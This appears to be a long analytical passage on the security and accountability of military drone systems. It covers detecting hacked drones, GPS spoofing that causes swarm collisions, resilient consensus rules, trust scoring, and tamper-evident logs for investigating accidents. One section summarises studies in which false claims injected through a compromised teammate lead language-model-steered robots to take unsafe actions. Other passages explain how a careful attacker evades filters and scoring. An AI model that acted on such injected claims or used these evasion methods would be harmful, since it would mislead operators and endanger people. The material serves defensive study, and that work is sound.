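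The dog analogy is even weaker when an enemy changes the system after training. Wood mentions electronic warfare and poisoned training data among the ways AI differs from animals, and notes that a fault in a networked system can spread to many platforms. An intruder might also do something close to secretly retraining a drone overnight from another country while leaving its usual habits intact, which nobody can do to a dog.

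How well a handler copes would depend on what the intruder changes. If the drone starts hesitating at rivers or taking wider turns, someone who has worked with it for months is probably the best person to notice. Durieux's advanced students responded faster than the beginners, which is consistent with this. But the handler might still blame an ordinary fault, as all of the students did.

A change that appears only in rare circumstances is much worse. Suppose an intruder alters the recognition software so that it ignores trucks with a certain mark on the roof, and suppose the handler would meet such a truck on one mission in a thousand. After 100 missions, the chance of having met one is

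$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095,$$

or less than 10 percent. The handler has meanwhile watched 100 missions in which everything went well and, quite reasonably, trusts the drone more than before. And meeting the truck may reveal nothing, because a drone that ignores a truck looks just like a drone that has found none.

Legitimate updates can also make a hack harder to recognise. Developers of long-range Ukrainian drones modify them every four to six weeks, and at that rate a drone's behaviour may change before its handler has got used to it. The handler then learns that unfamiliar behaviour usually means an update, so he may mistake the effects of a hack for one.

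Wood's proposal can be partly repaired. If handlers already try to break the system in training, instructors could also give them secretly altered versions and see whether they notice. Before each mission, the handler could check the processor's signed statement of its software version to confirm that the drone is running the software he trained with. This check would catch many software intrusions, but not a spoofed signal or training data that was poisoned before the model was signed. Wood makes the handler responsible for the AI's mistakes because judging when to release it is the handler's job. If an enemy has altered the drone in a way the handler could not detect, that reason for blaming him no longer holds, and the question becomes whether those who were supposed to protect the software are responsible.

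### What to put on the operator's screen

An independent cross-check is more useful than a fuller explanation for finding out whether a drone has been hacked. No experiment has compared the two directly, so this conclusion rests partly on argument. Once warned which drone to check, the Duke volunteers recognised most of the real attacks by comparing its camera view with the map. Research on explanations mostly concerns machines that have not been hacked but give imperfect advice, and a fuller explanation adds no protection if an attacker controls the data behind it. Explanations still help crews choose between plans and, once they know something has gone wrong, work out what happened.

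An independent cross-check must come from a source the attacker hasn't compromised. One look through a camera he hasn't reached is worth more than ten readings from a computer he has. When designers choose a cross-check, they should ask what else an enemy would have to break into to make it agree with the false display. A video feed on a separate link is better than one that passes through the navigation computer, and a second drone, or a soldier on the ground who can see the first one, may be better still. However, extra video uses bandwidth and creates radio signals that an enemy can detect, and a soldier can't watch a drone and the road at the same time.

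The screen should also make the check easy. The students in Durieux's study had an accurate map beside a false display, and many largely ignored the map. The pilots in Gontar's study received a warning that did not identify an instrument. A better alert would identify the drone and the reading in doubt, then show the camera view next to the map, preferably while the drone is over something recognisable. The operator would not have to decide immediately whether the cause was an attack or a fault, since taking manual control may be the right first step in either case.

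Sending the drone home automatically is riskier. If its position data is false, it may be unable to navigate home. The enemy may also have wanted it to turn back.

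## How a group of machines copes with a compromised member

A second drone can help a crew check the first only if its own data is reliable. Drones that work as a group exchange positions, headings and target sightings, usually with no person reading the messages. A compromised member is a machine that an attacker controls or feeds false data. The other drones may act on whatever it sends, so an attack on one can endanger the rest.

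### How one false position can crash another drone

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their flight by exchanging data. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated swarms in which an attacker falsified one drone's GPS position.

The control software in each drone balances three aims: reaching the destination, avoiding obstacles and other drones, and staying near the group. It turns each aim into a velocity and adds the velocities. In one example, drone 5 is steering round an obstacle when an attacker falsifies drone 4's position, and drone 4 drifts away. Drone 5's software responds to the wider gap by adding a velocity towards drone 4. The combined velocity now points at the obstacle, and drone 5 hits it.

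Drone 5's receiver is working, and its software does what its designers intended. Drone 4 flies on undamaged, so it would be hard to identify as the cause afterwards. Spoofing defences for single drones would probably miss the attack, because most ignore errors below about 10 metres, which are hard to tell from ordinary satellite error. That tolerance is reasonable for a drone flying alone. All five drones could therefore pass their own tests and still fail as a group.

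Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such attacks and ran it on 100 simulated missions for each combination of swarm size and false distance. The table gives the percentage of missions in which the program found an attack that caused a collision. None of the missions had a collision without an attack.

| False distance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 21 | 36 | 54 |
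| 10 metres | 49 | 59 | 74 |

Larger swarms did worse because their members fly closer together, which leaves less room to avoid an obstacle.

The simulation made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knew the route, the obstacle's position and the control algorithm. The researchers also changed the position readings in software instead of transmitting counterfeit signals. But the attacker did not need to read or alter any messages between the drones. Encrypting those messages would not help, because drone 4's position reading is already false when the drone encrypts it.

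The program found no attacks on another control algorithm, so a tester might have concluded that the algorithm was safe. A revised program found attacks on both algorithms, in an average of 60.2 percent of missions for one and 86.5 percent for the other, counting cases in which a drone merely stopped making progress. A force can run the same kind of search before a mission and retune the software if it finds a weakness. Successful searches with the original program took less than half an hour on average. Both algorithms are public, so an attacker who learned the route could run the search too.

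### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Every drone in a group can estimate some quantities for itself, such as the best common heading. The group can limit the effect of a false value for one of these quantities without knowing which member sent it.

Suppose five drones, all in direct contact, have to agree on a heading. Four honest drones, meaning drones that follow the agreed procedure, start with headings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees. An attacker controls the fifth, which sends 90. If each honest drone takes the plain average, all four turn to

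$$\frac{10+12+14+16+90}{5} = 28.4 \text{ degrees}.$$

If the compromised drone keeps sending 90, each new average moves the others closer to 90 degrees. After $n$ rounds their heading is $90 - 77 \times 0.8^n$, or about 82 degrees after ten. One machine that never changes its value can bring the whole group to any value its controller wants.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple remedy called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designers first choose a number $F$, the most compromised neighbours that any machine should be able to tolerate. A neighbour is a machine whose values it receives directly. In every round, each honest machine then does the following:

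1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With $F = 1$ and equal weights, the four honest drones calculate these headings in the first round:

| Own heading | Headings received | Dropped | New heading |
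|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 16, 90 | 90 | (10 + 12 + 14 + 16) / 4 = 13 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 16, 90 | 10 and 90 | (12 + 14 + 16) / 3 = 14 |
| 14 | 10, 12, 16, 90 | 10 and 90 | (12 + 14 + 16) / 3 = 14 |
| 16 | 10, 12, 14, 90 | 10 and 90 | (12 + 14 + 16) / 3 = 14 |

In the next round the drone at 13 moves to 13.75 and the others stay at 14, where all four eventually settle. The average of the honest headings was 13, so the attack still cost the group one degree. Three of the drones had dropped the honest 10 along with the false 90, because the rule removes extreme values without checking whether they are true. (Headings near north need an adjustment, since the plain average of 359 and 1 is 180.)

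LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if no machine has more than $F$ compromised neighbours, the values of the honest machines using this rule always stay within the range those machines started with. In the example, no false value could push an honest drone below 10 degrees or above 16. This guarantee is useful if the whole range is safe to fly in.

The rule would not have saved Yao's drone 5. Only drone 4 was measuring drone 4's position, so the others had no other values to compare with the false one. They would have needed some way to measure their distance from drone 4, such as a camera or a radio signal.

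### The price in radio links

Honest machines stay within the range of their starting values in any network, but whether they reach agreement depends on which machines receive values from which others. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight machines in two clusters of four. Each machine receives values from every other machine in its own cluster and from two machines in the other. The two clusters start at different values, and the designers have set $F = 2$. Every machine then drops the two values from the other cluster as extreme, so neither cluster ever changes its value. The group never agrees, even with no attacker, because its members discard honest values that differ from their own.

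A condition called $(2F+1)$-robustness rules this out. It requires that, for any two separate sets of machines in the group, at least one set contains a machine that hears directly from at least $2F+1$ machines outside its own set. With $F = 1$, that means three outside machines. One of the three may be compromised, and the rule may also discard an honest value, but at least one honest outside value remains and draws the two sets' values closer together.

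Five drones that all receive data from one another meet the condition for $F = 1$. A fully connected group needs at least nine members to tolerate two compromised neighbours. A larger group does not need to be fully connected, but each machine must receive data from at least $2F+1$ others. For $F = 1$, five drones therefore need at least eight two-way links, while plain averaging would work with four links in a chain. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stricter condition as the trade-off for a method that needs little computation. Earlier methods could work with fewer links, but the machines needed information about routes through the rest of the network.

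A swarm that protects itself against false data by communicating more may be easier to find, because more links generally mean more radio transmissions, which an enemy can detect and jam. *Securing Autonomous Systems*, a paper by Hayat, Reeve and colleagues at the University of Southampton and BAE Systems, similarly says that a machine that depends less on outside communication gives an adversary less to intercept.

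A swarm could communicate less if it has time to reach agreement more slowly. In one simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues randomly removed about half of the links in nine of every ten rounds. The uncompromised machines still agreed, but more slowly. Drones might therefore transmit sparingly and exchange values in full only occasionally. However, the simulation had only 14 machines and one attacker, and slow agreement would be little use to drones already close to their target.

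Directional radio beams also reduce the risk of detection, but they let a compromised drone send each neighbour a different value, whereas a broadcast sends the same value to every drone in range. The $(2F+1)$ condition is sufficient in both cases.

Checking whether a large network meets the condition is hard because a tester may have to examine every pair of separate sets. Five drones have 90 such pairs and twenty have about 1.7 billion. Drones also gain and lose links as they fly. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) proposes a quicker test based on the smallest number of neighbours that any honest robot has. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for networks that achieve the greatest robustness with the fewest links, which would also reduce transmissions.

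### False values that look reasonable

An attacker who understands the rule will send a plausible heading instead of 90. If the compromised drone in the example keeps sending 16, the honest drones settle at about 14.2 degrees, and if it keeps sending 10, they settle at about 11.8. After a flight of 10 kilometres, these two headings would put the group at points roughly 400 metres apart. An honest drone could have sent either value, so there is nothing for an alarm to detect.

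The attacker has even more influence in a sparser network. In the simulation with 14 machines, the compromised one had the most links. LeBlanc and colleagues note that it could have brought the group to any value within the honest range by starting at that value and never changing it. The best defence is to keep the range narrow. If good sensors keep the honest headings within a two-degree range, the attacker can steer the group only within that range.

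The value of $F$ also reflects a guess about what the enemy can do. It may be a good guess when each drone must be compromised separately, such as by capturing it or aiming a false signal at it. But if all the drones run the same flawed software, an intruder who gets into one may be able to get into all of them, in which case no number of links will help.

### Scoring the vehicles

Dropping extreme values protects the group from a compromised member but leaves that member in place. Other systems try to identify the compromised member by scoring each vehicle's behavior.

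Keshavarz, Shamsoshoara and colleagues (2020), in *A Real-time Framework for Trust Monitoring*, proposed a ground station that regularly scores every drone on three measures. One is the share of its tasks that it completes, where a task with an unknown outcome counts as half. A drone with six successes, two failures and two unknowns gets 0.7. Another is how far its energy use differs from the average of its neighbours. The last is how far it has strayed from its expected path, over a period long enough to allow for a detour round an obstacle. The total score is

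$$T = w_{\text{task}}T_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{energy}}T_{\text{energy}} - w_{\text{path}}T_{\text{path}},$$

where the weights $w$ add up to 1.

The station compares each drone's score with the scores of nearby drones. Strong wind makes all of them use more energy and stray from their paths, so their scores change together. If only one score changes, the station treats that drone as compromised. An operator does something similar when working out whether odd behaviour is an attack or a fault, but the station relies on the other drones for comparison.

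Keshavarz and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, with three drones and at most one under attack. The attacked drone's score stood out when an attacker flooded it with messages, spoofed its position or interfered with its tasks. The system recognised strong wind with 70 percent accuracy, and an operator who received so many mistaken reports would probably begin to ignore them.

In the formula, unusual energy use raises a drone's score and straying lowers it, so a drone that does both could end up with an ordinary total. In the simulated spoofing attack, the drone strayed so far that its score fell below zero, but a more careful attacker would divert the drone less. Comparing each measure separately would avoid the problem.

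A scoring system, like an operator's cross-check, needs observations that a compromised drone cannot falsify. Keshavarz and colleagues recognise that a drone may falsely report that it completed a task, and prefer evidence the station can check, such as whether the station has received pictures of the whole search area. However, the station takes the drones' locations from GPS, so a drone with spoofed GPS may appear to be on course. Energy readings have a similar weakness if they come from the drone's own telemetry.

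An attacker could also make the comparison misleading. If he spoofs every drone in the area by the same amount, their scores change together and the station may attribute the change to the weather. If he controls two drones out of three, the uncompromised one looks like the exception.

It is hard to decide how much of a drone's history to keep. Keshavarz and colleagues criticise systems that rely on a long record, because a drone with a good reputation can do a lot of damage before its score falls. Their own system starts a new record after every mission, so it could miss a drone that misbehaves slightly on each flight. A force could keep both a short and a long record, but would then have to decide what to do when the two conflict.

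The US Army has explored a similar approach for ground vehicles. *Soft Security Considerations for Unmanned Systems* (Mikulski, 2014) describes work at TARDEC, the Army's vehicle research centre, to put trust calculations inside the controllers of vehicles in an autonomous convoy, so that each vehicle can find the most reliable partners available. A convoy may not offer much choice, however, because a truck on a narrow road has to follow the vehicle in front. A low score for that vehicle may only be a reason to stop.

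Vehicles that score one another do not need a central station, which an enemy could attack. Keshavarz and colleagues object that mutual scoring uses more energy and radio traffic. It would also let a compromised vehicle accuse honest ones, and if the group expels members based on such accusations, an attacker could use the defence to break up the group.

### Groups steered by language models

Researchers have begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to plan for groups of robots. The robots then exchange claims in ordinary sentences, such as "the north gate is clear", and a rule for sorting numbers cannot filter these claims.

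Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, tested what happens when an attacker introduces false claims into a group of robots, either by talking to one robot from outside or by controlling one. They used three language models, five tasks and three ways of organising the robots. A robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept the same content when it arrives as a routine message from a teammate.

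The attacks worked under all three arrangements. When the robots talked directly to one another, the robot the attacker approached endorsed the false claim 96.7 percent of the time, and every endorsed claim then had an effect. When a central planner drew up a first plan for the robots to discuss, 97.8 percent of the attacks led to an unsafe action. When the planner stayed in charge and revised the plan after hearing from the robots, the attacks triggered 88.3 percent of the unsafe actions the researchers had defined. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show which arrangement is safest.

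Huang and colleagues then added a check of each claim's source and supporting evidence before any other robot could use it. Violations fell from 70.0 to 36.6 percent. That is a large improvement for a fairly simple measure, but a weapon that still broke its rules more than a third of the time under attack would be unusable.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) studied false reports in a task closer to a military one. In its simulation, four drones defended an area against two or four intruders for 40 seconds, and language models steered both sides. Either a single commander model assigned all the defenders' tasks, the defenders bid for tasks in an automatic auction, or each defender chose its own. In some runs, one compromised defender gave the others a false position for an intruder.

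| Team | Rise in runs with a breach (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | 12 | −4 to 27 |
| Auction | 5 | −6 to 16 |
| Independent | 3 | −14 to 21 |

All three intervals include zero, so the experiment does not establish that false reports harmed any of the teams, or that one team resisted them better than another. However, the commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 runs. In the other four network conditions, the auction team had the fewest breaches, at 15 percent, compared with 32 percent for the commander and 29 percent for the independent drones, probably because the auction stopped several drones from chasing the same intruder.

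The choice of model made a clearer difference. With false reports, intruders got past the commander in 22 of 60 runs when it used the cheap model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and in 4 of 60 when it used the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the gap is due to general ability, since GPT-6.1 Sol also did better without false reports (8 breaches, compared with 15). The simulation paused while the models answered, which typically took GPT-6.1 Sol 5.7 seconds, but real intruders would have kept moving.

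Ullah and colleagues also ran a test in which no defender was compromised but the whole team could make the same mistake. They showed the models pictures of intruders disguised as birds. The commander using GPT-6.1 Sol left intruders without a pursuer in 61 percent of its decisions, up from 16 percent. A one-sentence warning that some intruders might look like birds reduced this to 25 percent, but the cheap model remained easy to fool. The models did not always use the intruders' speed, which was better evidence because many flew faster than any bird. Although the test used only five starting positions, it illustrates a limit on every method that compares members of a group. Members that all run the same model may agree because they share its weaknesses.

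### Sharing data between services and allies

Armed forces want their machines to exchange data with each other and with allies' machines. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* argues that Ukraine has gained more from connecting its systems and data than from AI. Lee's *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* (2026) argues that better drones increase the need for allied systems to work together. NATO members pledged at their Ankara summit to make new drones, AI models and a military cloud interoperable, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations article *NATO's digital arsenal*.

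Common standards are already spreading. In March 2026, the United States and Britain signed a declaration to set common data standards for drone defences (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon, UK MOD to Establish Common Data Standards for Counter-Drone Technologies*). The US task force behind the declaration will require every system in its marketplace, which lists more than 1,600 systems and components, to meet the standard. The Army expected up to 25 countries to be able to buy from the marketplace.

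A common interface helps allies understand what each other's machines are doing, but it also gives an attacker a route between them. Someone who breaks into one country's drone may be able to send convincing false tracks to several others, and a flaw in the shared software could affect everyone who uses it. But standards can also remove weak points. If ten national systems are linked in pairs, each with its own translator, engineers have to build and protect 45 translators. With a common format, they need ten adaptors and can test each one more thoroughly.

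The effect on security also depends on what the allies share. Link 16, NATO's established battlefield data network, carries processed tracks, such as the position of an identified aircraft. ECFR explains that each radar system decides which echoes are real targets and discards the rest. An ally that receives only the track cannot check that decision. With the raw echoes, it could compare the track with its own radar data and perhaps find that the track is false, but raw echoes take far more network capacity to send and could reveal how well the radar works.

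Allies should at least label each track with its original source. Suppose three countries report the same aircraft, but all three reports come from one spoofed radar. A machine that drops one extreme value would still have two false ones left, although the attacker compromised only one sensor. Labels would let the machine count the three reports as one. The labels would also reveal which sensors a country has in the area, so some allies may prefer a code that identifies a common source without naming it.

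Security rules can also keep useful data from allies. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* finds that NATO members still hold intelligence data in separate national systems and share it selectively. It recommends that they adopt common standards, keep ownership of their own data, and base trust on technical measures that others can verify. One such measure could be a signed statement of each drone's software version, like the one that owners and handlers can check.

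Hayat and colleagues pointed out that when everything in a network is protected at the same level, many members of a mixed group lack the clearance to read any of it. They suggested deciding access by time, place and role, so that a drone receives what it needs for its current task. The drone could carry encrypted information from the start and receive the key only when it needs to read that information. This would also reduce radio traffic, since a key is much shorter than the information it unlocks.

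Removing a compromised member is harder than admitting a trusted one. Every other machine must receive a message that the member's credentials are no longer valid, and jamming may block that message. Allies also need to agree in advance on who may order a removal. A commander who cuts off an ally's data on suspicion loses the genuine tracks along with any false ones, and without the genuine tracks, the commander's drones may attack that ally's vehicles.

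## Finding out what went wrong when several autonomous systems acted together

A commander who cuts off an ally's drone because its tracks look false will want to know afterwards whether it was hacked or had a software bug. A hack calls for new encryption keys and a bug calls for repairs, so if the force gets the cause wrong, the real problem will remain.

Suppose a drone boat suddenly speeds up while another boat is towing it. A fault in the engine controller could have started the motor, an attacker could have sent the command, or an operator could have pressed the wrong button. Or every part could have worked as designed and the combination still failed. For instance, the route-planning software might have had no way to detect the tow, and so resumed the boat's route. Such an unforeseen interaction is hard to find because investigators who examine each part separately find nothing broken.

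Layered autonomy gives investigators more causes to consider. Each of $n$ components could be affected by a fault, an attack or an operator's error, which makes $3n$ possible causes. Interactions add another $2^n - n - 1$, one for each group of two or more components. Three components give $9 + 4 = 13$ possible causes, and six give $18 + 57 = 75$. Investigators can dismiss many of these quickly, but causes also combine, as when an operator's small mistake matters only because of a jammer.

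### The Navy's drone boats

The towing accident resembles a real one. On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour in California for a US Navy test when the vessel accelerated and capsized the boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports a Navy spokesperson's statement that, according to a preliminary investigation, an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. "Inadvertent" suggests that nobody intended the command, which makes an attack less likely, but the word fits someone pressing the wrong button, a bug or an interaction between systems equally well.

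A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos and reported both accidents in August 2025, in an article republished as TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles*. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat appeared to continue on its course afterwards, so its software may not have registered the collision.

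An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the Navy's vessels, and after the collision the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with the company. Reuters does not say that either boat was running L3Harris's software, so the pause does not show that the software was to blame. The company said it stood behind the product's safety. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

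In an earlier exercise, in May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril dismissed reports of its setbacks as selective negative press from competitors, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

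Idling is a sensible response for a lone boat that receives inputs it can't use, but near other boats it creates an obstacle. In May, the boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and in July a moving boat hit a stalled one. It is unclear why the moving boat didn't avoid the stalled one. Its sensors may have missed the boat, or its software may have detected it and steered badly. Investigators could tell which happened only from a record of what the sensors detected.

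The public has learned little more since. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added an entry for the towing accident, *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command*, which lists only DefenseScoop's original article. Meanwhile, the Navy kept using both companies' boats. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) describes the first American use of sea drones in combat, in which three of Saronic's Corsair boats attacked an Iranian naval base, and a live-fire exercise with BlackSea's boat that July. Tests are supposed to expose problems, and the Navy may well have found and fixed these, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

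### A constructed case

This hypothetical case shows what investigators would need. Firm A builds a sensor drone, firm B builds the tasking software, and firm C builds a strike drone.

At 10:00 the sensor drone photographs a missile launcher in a farmyard and labels it correctly. Enemy jamming blocks the datalink, so the drone stores its report and sends it at 10:07, when the link returns. The tasking software assigns the target to the strike drone, and an operator approves. By then the launcher has driven off, and a farm truck has parked in its place. The strike drone arrives at 10:12, finds a large vehicle at the reported position and destroys it.

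Firm A's drone stamps each report with the time of sending. Firm B's software discards sightings more than two minutes old, but its designers assumed the stamp showed when the photograph was taken. Firm C's drone checks only that a large vehicle is present, because its designers assumed someone else had already identified it. All three products meet their specifications. The jamming contributed, but nobody tricked the software into choosing the truck, and the operator approved what looked like a fresh sighting.

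At first, the investigators know only that a drone has hit a farm truck. They need different records for each step.

| Step | Records needed | What they would settle |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor drone reports a target | Original photograph, time of capture, software version, reading from each navigation source | Whether the software mislabelled a truck, and whether its navigation sources disagreed |
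| The report reaches the tasking software | Copies as sent and as received | Whether the report changed on the way |
| The tasking software assigns the strike | Sightings considered, the age calculated for each, the rules in force, the operator's screen and response | Whether the software or the operator broke the rules |
| The order reaches the strike drone | Copies as sent and as received | Whether the drone received the order that the operator approved |
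| The strike drone attacks | Video, navigation readings, any later commands | Whether it hit the vehicle in the order, and whether anyone tried to call it off |

Firm A's entry gives the photograph's capture time as 10:00, but at 10:07 firm B's software calculated that the photograph was a few seconds old. Neither entry looks wrong by itself, so the investigators find the cause by comparing the two. If the sensor drone had not kept the capture time, the investigators would have a photograph of a launcher and a video of a truck, and might reasonably suspect that an intruder had inserted an old picture.

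### How a tamper-evident log works

After such a strike, each firm might benefit from altering its own records, and an intruder might alter them to stay hidden. A tamper-evident log lets investigators detect any later alteration. Engineers can build one in four steps.

Each machine gives every event it records a time and a serial number. A missing serial number shows a gap in the record. The times are less reliable, because clocks drift and a spoofer can use false satellite signals to shift the clock of a drone that sets its time by satellite.

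**A hash chain.** A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number. Even a tiny change to the record produces a completely different number, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. The machine calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means placing one item after the other. If someone later changes record 3, then $h_3$ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

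**Signatures.** An intruder who controls the computer could change a record and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the machine signs the hashes with a secret key, preferably in a separate chip that never releases the key. The intruder may still be able to make the chip sign false entries. In 1998 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a related method that protects entries made before the break-in. The machine derives each entry's key from the previous one, then erases the old key. Someone who breaks in at entry 500 can forge entries from then on but cannot recover the keys for the first 499.

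**Storage off the vehicle.** None of this stops an intruder from deleting the whole log, and a strike drone that explodes destroys its own, so the machine needs to send a copy elsewhere. If it can't send everything, it can send just the latest hash. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, while a minute of video at 2 megabits per second is 15 million bytes. Investigators who recover the drone can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed the log since the hash was sent, but they can't use it to rebuild a burnt log.

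Investigators can also use one firm's log to check another's. If the sensor drone includes the latest hash from its log in its report, and the tasking software copies that hash into its own log, investigators know that the drone's entries up to that hash existed before the software recorded it, whatever the two clocks showed. The drone's firm could not then rewrite those entries without creating a mismatch with the hash in the other firm's log.

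### What an intact log leaves out

A drone with a spoofed receiver will record a false position, and the signature on that record proves only that the drone recorded it. To establish where the drone was, investigators need an independent record, such as the camera video, just as operators need an independent check in flight.

An entry for the June accident might show that an engine-start command arrived at 3:28 p.m. If the link accepted unsigned commands, as the PX4 autopilot does by default, the entry would not prove who or what sent the command. Even a signature identifies only the key, and somebody may have stolen the key or pressed the button by accident. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on civilian software agents, lists logs that "captured events but not context" among the gaps that attackers have always exploited. The log in the constructed case can show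 that the operator's screen displayed the sighting's age, but not whether he read it.

A log also doesn't show why a model chose a label. If the log contains the photograph and the exact software version, engineers can edit out a tarpaulin, run the model again and see whether the label changes. This shows whether the tarpaulin mattered, but the engineers may still not know why. Some software writes its own explanations. A log can prove when the software produced one, but Dykstra warns that a fluent explanation may not match the process that led to the output.

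### What the log gives an enemy

The details that help investigators are also useful to an enemy who captures the drone. Its log may contain the launch point, the search pattern and pictures of vehicles the drone failed to recognise. In the constructed case, an enemy could learn from the sensor drone's log that jamming delayed a report by seven minutes, and might try jamming again.

Sending the log by radio can reveal the drone's position. A single hash takes much less time to send than video, so a direction finder has less time to locate the drone, but a drone in radio silence cannot send even a hash. Drones with fibre-optic cables can send their logs without a radio signal, but only within the cable's range.

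A drone can protect its log in case of capture by encrypting it so that only headquarters can decrypt it. For each entry, the drone creates a temporary key, encrypts the entry with it, and then encrypts the temporary key with a public key from headquarters. It erases the unencrypted copy of the temporary key. Recovering that key requires the matching private key, which never leaves headquarters, so neither the drone nor anyone who captures it can decrypt earlier entries. If the hash chain covers the encrypted entries, an outside investigator can check the whole chain without reading them, and headquarters can release the temporary key for one entry without exposing the others.

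However, a mechanic in the field cannot read the log either, and anyone who steals the private key can read every log that the drones locked with it. Headquarters can also refuse to open an embarrassing entry. One remedy is to divide the private key among three holders so that any two can use it together. If the force is one holder and the other two are independent of it, the force cannot block an investigation by itself, but the other two could also open the log without its consent.

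Delaying release until tactics have changed reduces the harm, but other units may repeat the accident in the meantime. Summaries are even less risky, but whoever writes one has to decide what matters before anyone knows the cause. A summary of the constructed case could easily include the time of the report and omit the time of the photograph. Investigators should at least be able to check a summary against the sealed original.

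### Who is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever component failed. The truck owner's family could therefore, at least in principle, hold the state responsible, but that would not establish who should have prevented the strike.

Lawsuits against the manufacturers might fail. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from state-law claims over design defects under three conditions: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not. All three firms in the constructed case could plausibly use this defence in an American court, since each product met its specification and no firm knew about the conflicting time stamps.

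The operator approved the strike based on a screen that gave the wrong age for the sighting. Dykstra points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, but when a software agent approves it, nobody is responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. An operator who approves a strike just by trusting the software's figures doesn't solve this problem very well. Maathuis and Cools, in *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also report that it is difficult to attribute responsibility for unintended civilian casualties.

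The best candidate is the integrator, whoever joined the three systems together, because only the integrator could have compared their definitions of the time stamp. This works only if the force names an integrator before deployment and gives it access to all three logs and the power to stop the system. Suppliers may resist that access or be unable to provide it.

The US Navy has had trouble assigning much simpler responsibilities. Navy officials told GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, that the lack of formal responsibilities for managing robotic and autonomous programmes, as opposed to handling accidents, kept causing inefficiency and confusion. In December 2025 the Navy set up an office to consolidate 47 programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). Someone still has to name an integrator, which should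 be easier with one office in charge.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Testers can combine separate results for each product to estimate the reliability of the whole chain only if each product receives the kind of input used in its tests. Suppose each of the three products works properly on 99 percent of test missions. If those rates hold when the products work together, the whole chain should work on at least 97 percent of missions, even if the failures are related, because three failure rates of 1 percent add up to at most 3 percent. But if firm C tested its drone with orders based on fresh sightings, its 99 percent result is little evidence of how the drone will handle an order based on an old photograph.

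Engineers can do better by writing down what each part assumes and what it guarantees. Firm A guarantees the timestamp is within a second of sending, while firm B assumes it is within a second of the photograph. Comparing those two lines would reveal the conflict before a drone took off. DARPA's HACMS engineers did something similar inside a single aircraft when they checked a model of its permitted connections. The method is harder to use across three firms, and it works only for assumptions people think to write down. Firm C's designers may have left out their assumption that someone would identify the target first because it seemed too obvious to mention.

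Software updates make this harder. Dykstra recommends tracking the assumptions behind each claim about a system, so that people stop relying on the claim when an assumption fails. If three firms each update their software every five weeks, at different times, the combination changes about every twelve days. Full retesting at that pace is unrealistic because, as Maathuis and Cools note, safety-critical software often has millions of lines of code and is expensive to test comprehensively. The Navy may also have more combinations to test. Military Times reports that GAO wants the Navy to invest in technology that works across aircraft, boats and submarines. This could avoid duplicate work, but software moved from a boat to an aircraft still relies on assumptions made for the boat.

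Much as Yao's program searched whole swarms for weaknesses, testers can search the complete chain for failures by delaying messages, sending them twice or stopping one vehicle in front of another. No such search covers every case, so the force also needs a check at the last step that works even if earlier steps have failed.

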